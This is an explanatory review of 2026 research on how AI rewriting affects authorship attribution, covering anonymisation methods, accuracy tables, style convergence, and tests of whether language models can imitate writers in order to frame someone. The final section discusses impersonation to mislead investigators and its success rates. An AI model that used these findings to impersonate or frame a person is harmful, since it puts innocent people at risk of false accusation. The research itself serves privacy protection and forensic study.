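*The Assistant Erased You* (Malik and Awan, 2026) measured how much accuracy attribution systems lose when an AI assistant rewrites the query. The texts were personal blogs, Enron employees' emails, and Reuters news articles whose authors each cover a fixed beat. The two systems were LUAR, which compared each query with the average vector of a candidate's known texts, and a classifier that counts sequences of characters and words. Both had only the candidates' original writing to compare with, and the true author was always a candidate.

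A small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, did the main rewriting. The table shows the share of texts that each system attributed correctly before and after the model rewrote them for clarity and professionalism.

| Texts | Candidates | LUAR | Sequence counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blogs | 50 | 81.5% → 15.0% | 81.0% → 42.5% |
| Emails | 20 | 71.3% → 18.8% | 93.8% → 65.0% |
| News articles | 25 | 71.0% → 70.0% | 91.0% → 81.0% |

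An ordinary grammar corrector, which fixes errors without generating new text, lowered LUAR's score on blogs by 15 points, compared with 66.5 for the full rewrite. Most of the loss from rewriting remained even when the prompt asked the model to preserve the author's voice. People who use an assistant to polish their prose may therefore become harder to recognise without intending to.

LUAR's result on news is consistent with it identifying journalists by the subjects they cover. Attribution by function words became substantially less accurate on the same articles after rewriting, so the rewriting had changed their style. Reuters articles may also have had less individual style to begin with, since editors had already worked on them.

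The blog result is more relevant to most anonymous writers, and it does not depend on one model. Rewriting with GPT-4o-mini and Gemini Flash lowered LUAR's score on blogs by 58.5 and 60.5 points, respectively. Qwen2.5-1.5B is small enough to run on a laptop, so a writer can get this protection without sending the draft to an AI company.

With 20 bloggers to choose from, LUAR identified the author every time once it had eight original posts. When the posts were rewritten, its accuracy levelled off at about 50% as it received more of them, which is still ten times better than guessing.

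These figures are for an investigator who does not adapt. One who suspects that an assistant rewrote the text could run every candidate's known writing through a similar assistant before comparing it with the anonymous text.

### Paraphrase against models that name authors from memory

A language model that recognises an author from its training data can use a text's content as well as its style, so paraphrase should protect less against it. To test this, Desai and colleagues asked Gemini 4 Argon to rewrite texts so that the style was less identifiable but the meaning stayed the same. Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 then tried to name the authors. Argon rewrote each text twice, and the figures after rewriting are averages.

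| Texts | Opus 5.5 | Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Unpublished peer reviews by six people | 41.2% → 15.6% | 40.7% → 15.0% |
| Reddit comments | 16.8% → 10.4% | 10.0% → 6.9% |
| Published journal reviews | 20.8% → 14.8% | 23.5% → 15.2% |
| Short stories and novel excerpts | 20.1% → 16.4% | 18.6% → 15.8% |
| Research papers | 34.7% → 31.4% | 31.7% → 25.0% |

Rewriting papers did little to hide who wrote them from Opus 5.5, which is unsurprising because the model could often name a co-author from the title and abstract alone. A review of someone else's paper contains less about the reviewer's own work, so wording probably matters more for identifying reviewers. But the unpublished reviews come from only six people, and rewriting the published reviews reduced accuracy by only about a third, so the large drop on the unpublished reviews may not be typical.

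Rewriting did the least to hide well-known authors. Opus 5.5 correctly attributed 32 of the 34 stories by writers it rated very familiar, and still attributed an average of 27.5 correctly after rewriting. The researchers did not run this test with Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model in their other tests.

### Rewriting against a profile of the writer

A defence can also target one writer's habits. Khan, He and colleagues (2026), in *I Am No One*, had a language model read five of a writer's texts and describe their sentence length, vocabulary, tone and punctuation. The model then rewrote other texts by the same writer, with instructions to suppress those habits and keep the meaning.

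The attacks used classifiers built on DeBERTa and BERT, trained on the original texts of ten bloggers or nine Google reviewers. The table gives their F1 score out of 100 and how similar the rewrite is in meaning to the original, where 1 means identical.

| Instruction to the model | Bloggers: F1 | Bloggers: meaning | Reviewers: F1 | Reviewers: meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original text) | 66 | 1 | 77 | 1 |
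| Paraphrase | 37 | 0.75 | 29 | 0.79 |
| Rewrite in a neutral style | 24 | 0.69 | 23 | 0.75 |
| Suppress the habits in the profile | 26 | 0.70 | 21 | 0.71 |

The profile method hid authors better than plain paraphrase did, but its rewrites lost more of the meaning. Plain paraphrase kept the most meaning in both datasets and lost the fewest rare, informative words. It did worse only on fluency, although Khan and colleagues describe it as the most damaging version. The profile method turned one article about "human stupidity" into an article about "human behavior patterns".

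The profile may not be needed. Asking for a neutral style worked slightly better on blogs and slightly worse on reviews, and it needs no samples of the person's writing. The choice of model mattered more. With the same profile method, a different model, MiniCPM, kept more of the meaning (0.82 on blogs), but the attacker still reached an F1 of 49.

Adding random noise to the rewriting can hide authors almost completely, but it makes the text unreadable. This approach, called differential privacy, limits how much an output can reveal about the input. At its strictest setting, the attacker's F1 on blogs fell to 7, while perplexity, which measures how unexpected a language model finds the text, rose from 41 to about 8,800.

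Khan and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the method and retrains the classifier on rewritten reviews. The retrained classifier's F1 was 35, compared with 21 for one trained only on the originals. The defence still more than halved the original score, but a fair estimate of its strength should use the 35. All of these tests used at most ten candidates, and none used LUAR.

### Student posts and the clues that remain

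Universities often cannot share student forum posts with researchers, even with the names removed. Li and colleagues wanted rewrites that still sound like students but not like any particular student. Their method, SEAMS, works as follows:

1. One model reduces the post to bullet points, which keep the content.
2. Another replaces the academic content with blanks, which leaves an outline of the structure.
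3. The program finds 20 posts by students who write in a similar style and divides them into five groups, so that no student appears in more than one.
4. A language model writes five versions of the post, each imitating one group.
5. The program releases the version whose style vector is closest to the average of the five, after adding a little noise to that average.

The researchers tested the rewrites against an investigator who has other posts by every student. On posts from a large American university, LUAR's mean reciprocal rank was 70 times that of random guessing for the originals and 35 times for the rewrites. Guessing among 6,231 students gives about 0.0015, so the score fell from roughly 0.11 to 0.05. It also fell by more than half on Stanford course forums and on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites.

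A second test limited the candidates to students with a similar style and added an ordinary sentence encoder, which matches content. The table shows how many times better than guessing each one did:

| Posts | LUAR: original → rewritten | Content encoder: original → rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| University forum | 8.8 → 5.6 | 6.5 → 5.9 |
| Stanford courses | 13.3 → 8.5 | 9.5 → 9.2 |
| Stack Exchange | 12.5 → 7.3 | 14.9 → 14.2 |

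This is direct evidence that content clues survive a change of style. Rewriting barely affected the content encoder, which was then the better of the two at identifying authors on all three sets of posts. A faithful rewrite has to keep the content, so changing the wording cannot remove these clues.

The rewrites lost little usefulness. Classifiers trained on them to predict a post's subject, confusion or level of thinking did at most 1.8 points worse than classifiers trained on the originals. On the university posts, the SEAMS rewrites scored 0.87 for similarity in meaning to the originals, compared with 0.92 for a simpler method that just paraphrases each post. The simpler method also hid students better from LUAR, reducing its score to 21 times the guessing level. But its posts no longer sounded like students, and human judges preferred SEAMS on that point in 67% of comparisons. That matters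 to someone building a dataset, but an anonymous writer would usually be better off with the plain paraphrase. SEAMS also does not remove names or other personal details.

### Protecting many texts by one person

A pseudonymous account may publish hundreds of posts, and small traces of its author in each can add up. Ma, Squicciarini and Rajtmajer (2026) address this in *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* by choosing rewrites for a group of posts together.

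Their program first condenses each post, then has a language model write four new versions from the condensed text. It discards the two versions closest in style to the original. To choose between the others, it tries each one in its group and computes a vector for the whole group with LUAR. It prefers the version with the lowest score:

$$L=0.6\,s_{\text{partner}}-0.4\,s_{\text{crowd}}$$

Here *s*<sub>partner</sub> is the group's cosine with another group of posts by the same person, and *s*<sub>crowd</sub> is its average cosine with the eight most similar groups by other people. A version that gives cosines of 0.7 and 0.8 scores 0.10. One that gives 0.5 and 0.6 scores 0.06, so the program would choose it. The program favors posts that are unlike the author's others and like someone else's.

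The researchers tested this on 250 Reddit users who posted about financial hardship and on 250 bloggers. They used LUAR to try to match two groups of posts by the same person. Random guessing would put the right person in the top eight 3.2% of the time. The table shows how often LUAR did so for original posts and for rewrites by the language model Phi-4.

| Posts in each group | Reddit | Blogs |
|---|---|---|
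| 1 | 45.6% → 3.6% | 52.4% → 2.0% |
| 4 | 98.0% → 11.8% | 91.2% → 11.5% |
| 8 | 100% → 31.8% | 98.0% → 21.3% |
| 16 | 100% → 60.7% | 99.2% → 61.4% |

In this test, a single rewritten post is effectively anonymous, but a set of sixteen is not. Two older defences did worse with sixteen posts, at 75% and 98% on Reddit.

LUAR also guided the choice of rewrites, so Ma and colleagues added an attacker that the rewriting program had not used. This attacker compares counts of character and word sequences. Given sixteen Reddit posts, it ranked the right user in the top eight 79% of the time for original posts and 22% for rewritten ones, so the protection is not specific to LUAR.

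Both sides of the comparison were rewritten posts, unlike in Malik and Awan's tests. This is the situation of an investigator trying to link two protected accounts, but not of one comparing an anonymous account with signed writing. To test the second case, the researchers used the journalists' articles and tweets from *CROSSNEWS*, rewriting one kind of text and leaving the other unchanged. SELMA ranked the right journalist in the top eight for 5% to 8% of queries, against 1.6% for guessing. In the earlier tests on unaltered texts it did so for 42% to 50%, although the two set-ups may differ. The program also masked usernames, links and hashtags in this test, which accounts for some of the protection.

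The rewrites lost a noticeable amount of meaning. Rewritten Reddit posts scored about 73 out of 100 on an automatic test of whether they preserved the original's meaning. The researchers count it as a success that a rewritten post still names the writer's disease and their need for medical help, but a system like Lermen and colleagues' would use these details to find the person.

### When everyone uses an assistant

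If many people rewrite their text with similar assistants, their styles may converge and become harder to tell apart. Malik and Awan found that blog posts, emails and articles became less distinguishable from one another after rewriting.

There are signs of this outside experiments. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) tests whether software can infer researchers' native languages from the abstracts of their papers. Rewriting with a language model consistently weakened the clues. In older abstracts, it reduced them to about the level in abstracts published after language models became common. The most distinctive traces were the most resistant to rewriting. After rewriting, the software missed more Chinese authors, but was right more often when it identified an author as Chinese. Native language is only one part of a person's style, so this is indirect evidence about recognising individuals.

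In the journal reviews collected by Desai and colleagues, Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer for 45% of the reviews that Pangram classified as human-written, 24% of those classified as mixed, and 3.5% of those classified as AI-written. Reviewers who rely on AI may also be less well known, which could explain part of the gap. By contrast, Kiefer and colleagues found no consistent drop in accuracy on the German fan fiction site after 2022. The effect of AI assistants on accuracy probably depends on how many people in a community use them, and how heavily.

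If AI assistants make people's writing more alike, someone who avoids them may stand out more clearly. Heavy rewriting also leaves a trace. Malik and Awan suggest that rewritten text may escape AI detectors as well as authorship systems, but Fable 5.2 recognised AI prose in 81% of the texts in which a model had written or edited a person's ideas. An employer might therefore be able to tell that a complaint had gone through an assistant without learning who sent it.

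### Can imitation frame someone else?

People imitated others' writing to mislead investigators long before language models. Gupta and Ishihara cite the cases of Danielle Jones and Jenny Nicholl, in which the perpetrators sent text messages in the victims' styles.

Gupta and Ishihara tested whether six language models could imitate 100 Amazon reviewers, given a sample of each person's writing. They counted an imitation as successful if its LUAR cosine with the sample was above about 0.74. Pairs of reviews by the same person averaged 0.80, and pairs by different people averaged 0.63. Most models largely failed. Gemini 3 Pro came closest, but it copied sentences and phrases from the sample far more than people repeat themselves, so a simple check for overlapping text would detect the imitation.

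The researchers had chosen reviewers with a consistent style, and consistency was the best predictor of successful imitation, so most other people would probably be harder to imitate.

Zeng and Nini (2026), in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, reached a similar conclusion with GPT-4o. For each collection, they had it rewrite one text in the style of many different people, so that only the style varied. Established verification methods still rejected the imitations. But Gupta and Ishihara describe a 2025 study by Alperin and colleagues in which more elaborate attacks with open models succeeded up to 78% of the time. Simple prompting seems to be a weak way to frame someone, but a determined attacker may do better. Opus 5.5's imitations of Reddit users it knew well, made without any samples, are another reason to be cautious about assuming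 that simple prompting fails.

These tests measure whether an imitation can pass as the target's own writing. Framing someone can be easier when an investigator is choosing from a short list of suspects. An imitation with a cosine of 0.70 to the target's writing would fail Gupta and Ishihara's threshold, but the target would still rank first among ten colleagues if the other nine scored around 0.63.

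Rewriting can also accidentally implicate someone else. In Malik and Awan's blog test, LUAR had to attribute each of 200 posts to one of 50 bloggers. After the posts were rewritten, it named the right blogger for 30 and the wrong one for 170. People with an ordinary style are already the most likely to be matched wrongly, and a rewrite that moves a text towards a common style may add to their risk. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this danger in their own method, which makes posts resemble those of similar users. They recommend checking whether false matches concentrate on particular people, and taking extra care when the group of possible authors is small.
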